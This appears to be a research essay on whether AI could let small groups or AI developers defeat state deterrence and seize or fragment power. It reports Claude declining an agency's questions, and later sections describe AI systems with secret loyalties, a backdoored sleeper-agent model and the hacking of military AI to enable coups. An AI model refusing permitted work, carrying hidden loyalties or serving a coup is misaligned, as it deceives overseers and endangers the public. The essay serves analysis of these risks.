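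The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, and its share grew over time. Mack's theory does not easily explain this trend, because under it the gap in power should have mattered as much in 1850 as in 1950. Arreguín-Toft also objected that strong states often fight distant wars as if their survival were at stake, and that Mack could not explain why some of these wars end quickly.

His own explanation depends on how the two sides fight. A *direct* approach attacks the enemy's armed forces, as in a conventional battle. An *indirect* approach attacks the enemy's will to continue, as guerrillas do by avoiding battle and gradually adding to the enemy's losses. Bombing or terrorising civilians is also indirect. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's power. If the approaches differ, the war lasts longer and the stronger side loses patience.

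| | Stronger side won | Weaker side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 76% | 24% | 2.7 years |
| Opposite approaches | 37% | 63% | 4.9 years |

Opposite approaches also became more common, rising from about 6 per cent of these wars in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 per cent after 1950.

The 63 per cent figure comes from very few wars. A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces a version of the table extended to 2003, in which the two sides took opposite approaches in only 22 wars and the same approach in 151. The weaker side won about 14 of the 22 and about 35 of the 151. Most of its victories therefore came in wars that the theory predicts it would lose.

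Some of the coding also favours the weak, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That makes sense for judging whether a great power got what it wanted, but guerrillas in a stalemate have not taken over a country. He also had to give each war a single label, so he classed the Vietnam War as one of opposite approaches overall, although it included four different combinations of strategies.

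Lyall and Wilson describe a similar change in *Rage Against the Machines*. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but became less and less likely to do so in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson attribute much of this to mechanisation, because soldiers who travel in vehicles have less contact with local people and find it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else. In the model's terms, mechanisation gave these armies more firepower but made attribution harder.

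These findings are only a rough guide to whether a small group could overthrow its own government. Many of the strong powers that lost were foreign and could withdraw, whereas a government under attack in its own capital cannot. Mack argued that the political limits on force largely disappear when a state's survival is at stake. But ordinary soldiers may not think their own survival is at stake, since a conscript can expect to live through a change of president.

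The guerrillas in these wars also had two advantages that a small group of plotters usually lacks. According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrilla warfare requires a refuge, such as mountains or a friendly border region, and a population willing to supply food, information and recruits.

A state can sometimes defeat guerrillas by attacking the people and places that shelter them. In the nineteenth century, Russian forces cleared so much of Chechnya's forest that they could bring up heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed. But brutality may provoke opposition at home or intervention from abroad, and using it against a government's own citizens also gives them less reason to stay out of the fight.

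Finally, like Singh's data on coups, these datasets leave out everyone who thought their chances were too low to try, so they cannot show how often deterrence works.

### Can a state deter terrorists?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars concluded that terrorists could not be deterred, and the Bush administration said so directly in its 2002 security strategy. Trager and Zagorcheva identify three arguments for this view and consider each too sweeping. The arguments are that terrorists are irrational, that they are willing to die, and that they have no "return address" at which a state could retaliate.

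They answer the first objection by arguing that terrorist groups generally choose methods that suit their goals, even if some individual members do not. Deterrence requires only that a group give some weight to what it could lose.

The second argument may be true of a suicide bomber in the last minute before an attack. But a large attack also needs people to provide money, documents and shelter, and many of them want to go on living comfortably. The September 2001 plot took about five years from the first recruitment, and at each stage the state had a chance to threaten someone.

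Trager and Zagorcheva add that threats work best early, when success is still unlikely. The model above gives the same result. If the plotters have a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected punishment for failure (q × L) must exceed 100 to deter them. If they are just starting and have a 10 per cent chance, it must exceed only about 11. But early preparations are also the hardest to detect.

Trager and Zagorcheva answer the third argument by saying that a state can threaten a group's cause even when it cannot find the group's members. Many groups care most about a local conflict, and a powerful state can often tip that conflict for or against them. In the southern Philippines, the American and Philippine governments accommodated some of the aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a large Muslim separatist group, and could withdraw these concessions if the group helped al-Qaida. They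 argue that such threats can keep groups from working together and may even persuade them to inform on each other, whereas attacking them all gives them a common enemy.

Later events partly support them. The Front signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leader became head of a new autonomous regional government in 2019. However, in 2015 police commandos found a wanted foreign bomb-maker living in an area where the Front was strong, so it had either tolerated him or been unable to keep him out. The Front may also have made peace for other reasons, such as exhaustion after decades of war.

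Threats can also limit violence without ending it. If a group can keep fighting at a low level but expects a devastating response to a larger attack, it may keep its attacks small. The state then has to tolerate those attacks, which may be politically difficult. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues more broadly that deterrence could work in theory, but that the policies it requires would conflict with America's core values.

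This approach is harder to use against a group that wants to rule. The Philippine government could offer the Front autonomy in one region because the Front could accept less than the whole country. A government has nothing similar to offer people who want to replace it, and Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is generally impossible when the two sides want exactly opposite things. Deterrence is more promising against the plotters' helpers. An accountant or engineer who expects no place in the new government has less to gain from a coup than the plotters do, and may lose as much if it fails.

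Even committed plotters may hold back from small attacks while they prepare a larger one, a delay that Trager and Zagorcheva call *temporary deterrence*. This gives the state more time to find the group, but if the state fails, the group will be stronger when it acts.

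## How AI could weaken or strengthen that deterrent

AI could affect all five conditions a state must meet to deter a group at home: attribution, reach, speed, will and obedience. Premise 3 is true only if these changes favour small groups overall and those groups become strong enough to think a challenge is worth the risk.

### Identifying the group

Police often break a conspiracy by persuading one member to testify against the others. If a plotter replaces an accomplice with an AI system, police have one fewer person to persuade. AI agents can also make it unclear who intended an attack, or whether anybody did. For example, no person ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its own agents. A group that used agents to attack a government could claim that the agents had acted on their own, and prosecutors might struggle to prove otherwise.

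But AI services often keep records. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police found questions he had asked ChatGPT while planning the attack. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can delete such records, but the customer of a commercial service has to trust the company to do it.

A state could also use AI to search everyone's communications for signs of a plot. But plotters are rare, so even an accurate system could flag mostly innocent people. If 500 people in a country of 50 million are plotting, and an AI system flags 99 per cent of plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 495 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people. The list would help detectives who checked each name, but a government that punished everyone on it would punish about a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

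Even so, any one innocent person would face only a 0.1 per cent risk, so most people would still be much safer obeying the law. The errors would weaken deterrence more if they fell mainly on one group. If the system flagged a tenth of the young men in a restless province, young men there might conclude that staying at home would not protect them.

### Reaching what the group values

If AI replaced a group's bookkeepers and engineers, the group would no longer need the helpers whom the state can most easily deter. Its remaining members would be harder to deter, on average, than the members of a traditional conspiracy.

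Police may also be unable to take away the group's software. Seizing a printing press stops a rebel's newspaper, but a group that loses a laptop may have copied everything on it to a server abroad.

The plotters themselves can still go to prison, and much of the AI they might use depends on things a state can find. The most capable models run in large data centres of specialised chips, and the companies that operate them can close a customer's account. Only a group that settled for an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid relying on those data centres and companies.

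### Acting in time

A state has to stop a challenge before it succeeds, so the relative speed of the two sides matters. Suppose attackers have to pass several barriers in turn, and have an even chance of getting through each one before the defenders catch them. They then have a 12.5 per cent chance of passing three barriers and about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing ten. If AI makes the attackers twice as fast and does nothing for the defenders, the attackers' chance at each barrier rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Their chance of passing three barriers rises to about 30 per cent, but their chance of passing ten is still less than 2 per cent. If AI also doubles the speed of detection, the original odds return.

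*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) analyses a more detailed model of this kind for computer security. It finds that relative speed matters most when there are few defences, and that it is hard to say which side AI will speed up more, since many methods on both sides are already fast. Defenders have some advantages, since they can slow down risky processes, for instance by requiring human approval, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

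A government can build in similar delays by requiring two officials to approve an unusual military order. But these delays can slow the response to a plot as well as the plot itself. Some of the units that might have stopped Wagner's column may have been waiting for orders. With AI, a president could learn within seconds that a mutiny had begun, but troops would still need hours to cross the country.

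### Willingness to use force

AI could make leaders more willing to use force by letting them send drones instead of risking soldiers' lives, and by giving them enough information to arrest ten people instead of surrounding a district. Schelling's rioters climbed on tanks because they did not believe the crews would fire. A state with milder, more precise weapons could make threats that people would believe.

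AI could also help a group threaten retaliation if the state acts against it. If the group could shut down a region's electricity, leaders might leave it alone, much as the police left the chemist alone in Conrad's novel. In the earlier model, if attribution is 0.8 and the group's threats reduce the leaders' will from 0.7 to 0.2, the chance of success the group must expect before it acts falls from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent.

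Such a threat also has to be credible. The leaders must believe that the group can cause the blackout and that it won't if they leave it alone. The group could prove its ability by causing a small blackout, but engineers might then find the flaw it had used and repair it. A threat to start an epidemic is even harder to believe, because the disease could kill the plotters and their families, though leaders might believe it from a group that seemed not to care about that.

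### Forces that cannot refuse

In Leipzig in 1989, East Germany's leaders could not be sure that their forces would fire on protesters. Soldiers may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd or fear ending up on the losing side, but these reasons would not apply to armed drones and robots. A state that relied on such machines could make more credible threats against small groups, and also against peaceful protesters.

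However, some AI systems do refuse instructions. The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued in court in 2026 that people could die if Anthropic's AI model Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found this concern reasonable, partly because Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. That agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, a force built on such models would obey orders only as far as the developer had trained the models to.

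Automated forces can also fail all at once. Suppose a state needs three of its ten automated units, and all ten run the same software, which has a 90 per cent chance of working. If the software fails, every unit fails, so the state has a 90 per cent chance of getting the three it needs. The ten human units in the earlier example gave a 95 per cent chance, even though each had only a 50 per cent chance of obeying, because they decided independently. Splitting the automated units evenly between two unrelated systems, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, would raise the state's chance to 99 per cent.

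It is worse for a state to have its military AI systems captured than disabled, because captured systems would fight for the plotters. Forethought describes a coup in which hackers disable some of a country's military AI systems and seize control of others. Plotters outside the military would then not need the rank that helps generals win over other officers, because a compromised drone would obey whoever controlled it.

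This danger depends on how far armies automate. In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet observed swarms in combat choosing and attacking targets without human input. By 2025, some Ukrainian units were using a more limited system, in which a person picks the target and the drones coordinate the strike among themselves. Armies that still depend on people at every stage would be much harder to capture by hacking, but their soldiers could still refuse orders.

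### What small groups have done with drones

Drones are the clearest case of a small group gaining a weapon that only states used to have. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021, and Kempkey and colleagues report 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian authorities later investigated reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. But the attacks had already increased before those reports, which concern the spread of human piloting skills rather than AI.

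The Mexican state did not deter these attacks. But the cartels mostly want to protect their business and fight their rivals. They would gain little from running the country's schools and hospitals, and an open attempt to seize the capital would give the government a much stronger reason to use its full strength.

Syria is a better test, because a non-state actor with drones did overthrow a government there. In December 2024, President Bashar al-Assad fled the country after an eleven-day offensive led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist armed group. Ukraine had reportedly sent the group about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators. According to reporting that Kempkey and colleagues cite, this help played only a modest role. But the group had also been making its own drones since 2019, so its drones as a whole may have mattered more.

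Other causes were probably more important. Many of Assad's soldiers abandoned their posts, and his main protectors, Russia and Iran, were weakened or busy elsewhere. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham also had thousands of fighters and had run a government in north-western Syria for years, so it was not a small group that technology had suddenly made powerful.

### Cyberattacks in tests and in practice

In spring 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public. The institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit security flaws by itself. A small group with such a model could do work that once required a team of specialists.

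The institute runs such tests on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Success on a range shows that a model can link many steps, but not that it could do so unnoticed in a well-defended ministry. A practice network may have nobody watching for intruders, and the attacker loses nothing by setting off an alarm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face faced a real company's defences, so the incident is stronger evidence of what AI can do outside a test, although an AI company is less heavily protected than a nuclear command system.

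Even a successful attack on important infrastructure may have only brief effects. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. An outage that short could help a coup already under way, but the hackers would need allies ready to exploit the confusion.

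### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology conflicts, partly because different studies measure different things. A randomised trial of 153 people, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested whether AI chatbots helped beginners do practical laboratory work. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the main set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure.

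Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved considerably since then.

A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant improvement when people used AI to plan a biological attack. But Kempkey and colleagues say a December 2025 RAND report found that current models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons.

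The trial and the 2025 report could both be right, because a model may give good instructions that a beginner cannot carry out. Experienced biologists might gain more from a model than the trial's beginners did, so the trial's result is less reassuring about a group that already has a trained scientist.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biological attack already has an advantage over defence, which AI may increase. Vaccinating a population takes longer than repairing software, which a state can do overnight.

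### Does more investment favour attack or defence?

Improvements in AI may help attackers at one stage and defenders at another. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises an influential 2019 argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that, in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both already invest a lot.

Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss, an average of 100 × p × (1 − p). The last two columns of the table show what happens if defenders are half as likely to find each flaw, or do not search at all.

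| Attackers' chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if defenders search equally well | Usable flaws if defenders are half as good | Usable flaws if defenders do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 99 |

If attackers and defenders are equally good at finding flaws, the danger rises as both improve until each finds half the flaws, then falls, but it never falls if defenders remain half as good as attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes a similar point about organisations that neglect security, because Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only defenders who invest in it. Many local governments and hospitals, for example, use old software and have few security staff.

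An average of one usable flaw may also be too many, since an attacker may need only one. In the bottom row, even defenders who search as well as the attackers have about a 63 per cent chance of leaving at least one usable flaw. But if both sides use the same AI model, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders who searched first.

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start by letting companies that run important infrastructure use Mythos before the public could. In the example, if defenders have found 90 per cent of the flaws by the time attackers can find 50 per cent, an average of only five usable flaws remain, instead of 25. But early access also lets a private company decide whose systems are protected first.

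The argument only partly fits premise 3. It assumes that investment grows on both sides, but a state can spend thousands of times as much as a small group. If the state spends well, this should move it towards the safer end of the curve in areas such as software. In other areas, more investment may never favour defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. It adds that even a very capable AI system for studying proteins might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker system.

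The term "offence-defence balance" also has several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that it can refer to how likely attacks are, how much damage they do, how well they work as coercion or how much effort they take. The paper therefore suggests that a single verdict on which side is ahead may not be very useful. For example, AI could make break-ins easier while better backups made each one less harmful. Premise 3 depends mainly on whether a group could use its attacks to take and keep control.

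### Harming a state and governing one

The evidence that AI could help small groups cause harm is stronger than the evidence that it could help them govern. To govern, a group would need millions of people to pay taxes, follow court orders and go to work every day, and would need somebody to notice and respond when they do not, whereas causing a blackout requires success at one place and time.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money, and its leaders wanted to replace the government. In March 1995, members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Police raided the cult's buildings two days later and arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara, in May. The cult had made a weapon of mass destruction, but it never came close to ruling Japan.

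A deadlier weapon would not necessarily have brought the group closer to power. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups with close ties to a local population have a reason to avoid catastrophic violence, because it could alienate the people who supply their recruits and resources. A group that wants to rule depends even more on public cooperation. Mass killing may also persuade hesitant soldiers to fight the group.

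A group might instead try to rule through threats. Schelling thought that making people act was usually harder than making them hold back. The state can meet a demand not to arrest the group by doing nothing, and the group will know at once if the police disobey. Governing through threats, however, requires continuous work from officials, who can delay, misunderstand or lie. AI might let the group check whether officials were obeying, but only with access to the government's systems.

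Causing harm can help a group take power if its other preparations are complete. Singh's account of coups implies that a few hours of confusion could decide a coup if the plotters used that time to convince the army that they had won. Cutting loyal commanders' communications would then be more useful than destroying a city. A dozen hackers could cause that confusion but couldn't use it to take power. The people best placed to do so are insiders, or movements like Hayat Tahrir al-Sham that already have fighters and administrators.

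### When the challenger is an AI developer

An AI developer is an unusual challenger because the state may already depend on it. Unlike a secret cell, it would be easy for the police to find, because it has named directors, registered offices and data centres that cannot be moved quickly. But if the army, tax office and hospitals all use its systems, acting against the company could damage the state too.

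The US defence department's dispute with Anthropic shows some of the pressure each side can apply. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

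On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. After Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared it a supply chain risk under two laws.

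But the state could not stop using Claude at once. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the Department of War was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

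But the dependence did not last long. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department expected to finish moving its classified work to other systems within weeks. If it kept to that schedule, it replaced a major AI supplier in about seven months. It could do this because other companies sold comparable models. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers.

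Courts have limited the state's power over Anthropic without removing it. In August 2026, the California court ruled that one of the two declarations was illegal and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim and attributed the declaration to the failed contract talks. The court also held that the law did not require Anthropic to have acted maliciously.

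On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse argues that the full court will probably agree because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The declaration stays in force in the meantime. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

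The punishment hurt Anthropic but did not cripple it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. Yet Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026. Losing a government as a customer may therefore be a weak deterrent for a company with enough other customers. A state has much stronger measures, such as arresting directors or seizing data centres, but the government never came close to using them in this dispute.

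It was also a disagreement over a contract, not an attempt to take power. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and it fought the declarations in court. A company that could remotely switch off an army's systems would be far more dangerous, but Anthropic had little technical control over the military's version of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither see directly how the department used the model nor enforce its restrictions through the software.

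The state's position would also be weaker if one company had a system far better than any other. The department could not switch to an equally good supplier, and the company might use its system to prepare for a confrontation. A government could still send police to the data centres, but it would have to recognise the danger first. If the company used its best models only internally, officials might not know how capable they were. Even a successful raid could leave the state with computers it did not know how to operate, unless enough of the company's engineers were willing to help.

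Most states could not send the police, because no leading AI developer has its main offices or data centres on their territory. The European Union relies instead on its control over access to its market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers give an ordinary business good reasons to obey the law, but they would do less to stop a company that expected to become more powerful than its regulators. Withdrawing a widely used model could also hurt European hospitals and factories before it hurt the developer.

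## Whether a weakened state leads to concentrated power or to fragmentation

Premise 4 is that groups which overcome a state concentrate power instead of fragmenting it. Both have happened. In Somalia, rebels drove out President Siad Barre in January 1991 and then fought each other, and no government has controlled the whole country since. In Afghanistan, rival militias took Kabul in 1992 and fought over it for four years. The Taliban, which did not exist in 1992, then captured the city and went on to rule most of the country.

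### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are about equally powerful. The corridor is the range between a state that can oppress people (the "despotic Leviathan") and one that cannot protect them from each other (the "absent Leviathan").

The state and its citizens both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only if each grows strong enough to keep up with the other. If a government hires more tax inspectors, for example, citizens need courts that can hear more complaints.

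New technology can upset the balance of power between a state and its citizens. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted by introducing social security and formal bargaining between unions and employers.

Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, depending on whether the government or private groups adopt it faster. A government that adopted it faster could enforce every minor rule. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs, as many human drivers do without being fined. AI-equipped cameras could make everyone obey the law that strictly. If private groups adopted it faster, they could hide money in complicated company structures, invent false identities and create more activity than officials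 could follow.

The theory is less helpful on premise 4 because it treats society as a single side. A state might lose ground to one enormous company, which would concentrate power, or to a thousand small militias, which would disperse it. Whether power is concentrated also depends on scale. A warlord who rules one valley can decide for everyone in it without their consent, so a country can fragment while power becomes more concentrated in each of its parts.

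Samuel Hammond, who wrote the paper with Bullock, applies the theory to two mountainous countries, Switzerland and Afghanistan, in the essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). Switzerland's 26 cantons largely govern themselves, but within a shared and reliable legal order. The Afghan state was too weak to keep order, and Hammond argues that this gave the Taliban an opening because they could offer order where nobody else did. If he is right, an absent Leviathan can lead to a despotic one.

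### Governments that break up or retreat

In a later essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond predicts that governments slow to adapt to AI will either break up or shrink to a few core tasks. Private organizations would take over the rest, including much of the work of keeping people safe.

He expects this partly because private organisations can do things that a constitutional government cannot. A casino can track how much its customers drink, and a comedy club can take away its audience's phones. If AI made dangerous tools cheap, people might pay to live in private towns that scanned every visitor and kept out anyone suspicious.

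Hammond gives Uber as an example of a similar change. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and private platforms took over much of the work of checking drivers and setting fares. The city had lost its old system of control, but it built a new one. In 2018 it limited the number of ride-hailing cars and approved minimum pay for their drivers.

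Hammond's scenario for the United States runs to the 2040s. AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private AI judges. Tax revenue falls because AI accountants make everyone's affairs too complicated to audit. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras. Eventually many cities turn themselves into company towns, militias roam the countryside between them, and the army deals mainly with domestic threats. Hammond calls this informed speculation, and the scenario assumes that the government hardly adapts.

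Nobody rules this imagined America, so premise 4 would be false there. But Hammond doubts that small jurisdictions can last. In the earlier essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he argues that they are easy to conquer, so they tend to merge, agree on common laws and form alliances. He thinks Europe's small kingdoms became nation-states this way after the invention of printing. In his scenario, strong states eventually use AI to conquer failed neighbours. This concentrates power again, but in the states that adapted well rather than in the groups that weakened the others.

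By making monitoring easier, AI may also strengthen central government from the start. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could supervise distant officials more easily, and the federal bureaucracy grew. Hammond still expects liberal governments to lose power overall, because constitutions limit what they may monitor and private organisations adopt AI faster.

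### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

The most detailed case for concentration is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought. They identify three risk factors, all of which require AI that surpasses human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy.

One risk factor is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. Human officials and soldiers can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. AI systems might do none of these things. A leader could have legitimate reasons for wanting them to obey; a president, for example, is often the lawful commander of the armed forces. But if the army buys robots in a hurry during an international crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which comes first, the robots might obey an illegal order.

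AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve an institution while serving someone else. The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy AI-controlled weapons without knowing that they would obey him.

A small part of this is already possible. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But Forethought thinks this kind of deception is basic and easy to discover, and that it would currently be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a major AI system without colleagues noticing. The danger would grow if AI systems replaced those colleagues.

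The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. By April 2025, only three companies had held the top score on a difficult science test for AI. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink, either as costs rise or because a government merges them into one national project. Access could also narrow within each developer. Companies now give many researchers their best models because the researchers need them to build the next ones. If AI took over that work, access might be limited to a few executives.

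The three risk factors can reinforce each other. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plant secret loyalties that weaker systems could not detect, and then use the compromised systems to give his opponents bad advice.

### Four military routes

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI.

| Route | What must already be in place | Who might use it |
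|---|---|---|
| A flawed chain of command | Military AI that obeys one person | A head of state or senior officer |
| Secret loyalties | Military AI that somebody corrupted during development | Most likely the head of an AI developer |
| Hacking | Widely used military AI with flaws that one group can find and others cannot | A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else |
| A rapid, secret build-up of weapons | Exclusive access to AI that can design weapons, and automated factories to make them | The head of an AI developer, a head of state or a senior officer |

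Only the last route would work against an army that had not yet automated. Today, a private army takes years to build and needs so many workers that a government would notice. Forethought argues that one AI developer could eventually do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could do the manufacturing without workers who might reveal it.

In its illustration, a company grows rich and builds factories and general-purpose robots in the open, and makes weapons only when the government tries to break it up. It therefore has to keep its weapons-making secret only briefly, but the government would have watched the company's industrial power grow for some time and could have acted earlier. The company would also need machines that could replace nearly all human labour, including in mines and at suppliers it did not own. Without them, any of those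 suppliers could ask questions or stop deliveries.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says that an attacker who controlled about 10 per cent of an automated military could seize power if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This follows from Singh's account of coups, in which a minority wins because nobody else resists.

Davidson also explains why some military coups do not last. Officers in Ghana once handed power back to civilians after many parts of society turned against them. A modern country needs doctors, engineers and clerks, who can make it ungovernable by refusing to work. Sufficiently capable AI could replace them, so a coup leader might no longer need their cooperation.

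None of this is direct evidence about what a small outside group could do. Forethought considers AI executives, heads of state and military officials the most likely perpetrators, and most of the routes depend on positions they already hold. Of these, only AI executives are non-state actors. A militia cannot write the rules that an army's robots follow or train the model that controls them.

### Tools for everyone and tools for a few

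Premise 2 is strongest when many groups have powerful AI, but premise 4 is strongest when only one does. Forethought accepts that groups with equal access to AI could check each other.

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of one group's lead. Suppose ten groups fight until one controls the whole country. The leading group has strength s, and each of its nine rivals has strength 1. The leader's chance of winning is

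sᵐ / (sᵐ + 9)

where m measures how much an advantage in strength matters. Mountains lower m, because weak groups can hold out there. A weapon that lets the stronger side win quickly raises it.

| Strength of the leading group | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lead) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 47% |
| 10 | 53% | 99% |

If all groups have equal tools, none has more than a 10 per cent chance. A modest lead matters only if AI also makes fighting more decisive.

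The weaker groups could also join forces. If all nine fought as one group of strength 9, a leader of strength 2 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of winning when m is 3, and a leader of strength 10 would have about a 58 per cent chance. AI that helped strangers reach and keep agreements would make such an alliance easier to form, so the technology that makes premise 2 plausible could make premise 4 less plausible.

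The model assumes that someone eventually gains control of the whole country. No one has in Somalia, and a country could remain divided if each group needed fewer resources to defend its own territory than to conquer its neighbours'.

Power could become concentrated in three ways even if AI were widespread. One group might have a temporary lead, have much more computing power, or exploit disorder that others caused.

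### A temporary lead

Even if everyone eventually gets the same AI, some actors will get it before others. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

How much a gap of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. The table shows how many times more capable the leading model would be under three assumptions about how quickly capability doubles.

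| Gap | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |

"Capability" is loosely defined here, and a model that is twice as capable does not make an army twice as strong. But the last column shows why Forethought worries about AI that can do its own research. If progress became much faster, a delay that now seems minor could leave everyone else far behind.

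A lead is useful only if the group can act before rivals catch up. Suppose a company needs 18 months to build an automated army and its rivals are four months behind. For the last 14 of those months, the rivals will have AI as good as the company had when it started, and they can use it to look for the army or build their own. If the company needs only three months, it finishes before they catch up. A cyberattack might take even less time, so a short lead is more dangerous in software than in manufacturing.

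The published estimates may understate how far ahead companies are, because they use new models internally for months before releasing them. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months, and open-weight models match it four months after its release, the company's leaders are seven months ahead. Forethought adds that they could use this time to extend their lead, for instance by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

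The estimates point the other way for a militia or criminal network. A group that relies on open-weight models is always behind the leading developers and has no lead over other groups that download the same models. It might still be ahead of the police, since a police force that takes three years to buy new software could face criminals whose AI is only a few months behind the best. The short gap between open-weight and leading models is therefore better evidence for premise 2 than for premise 4.

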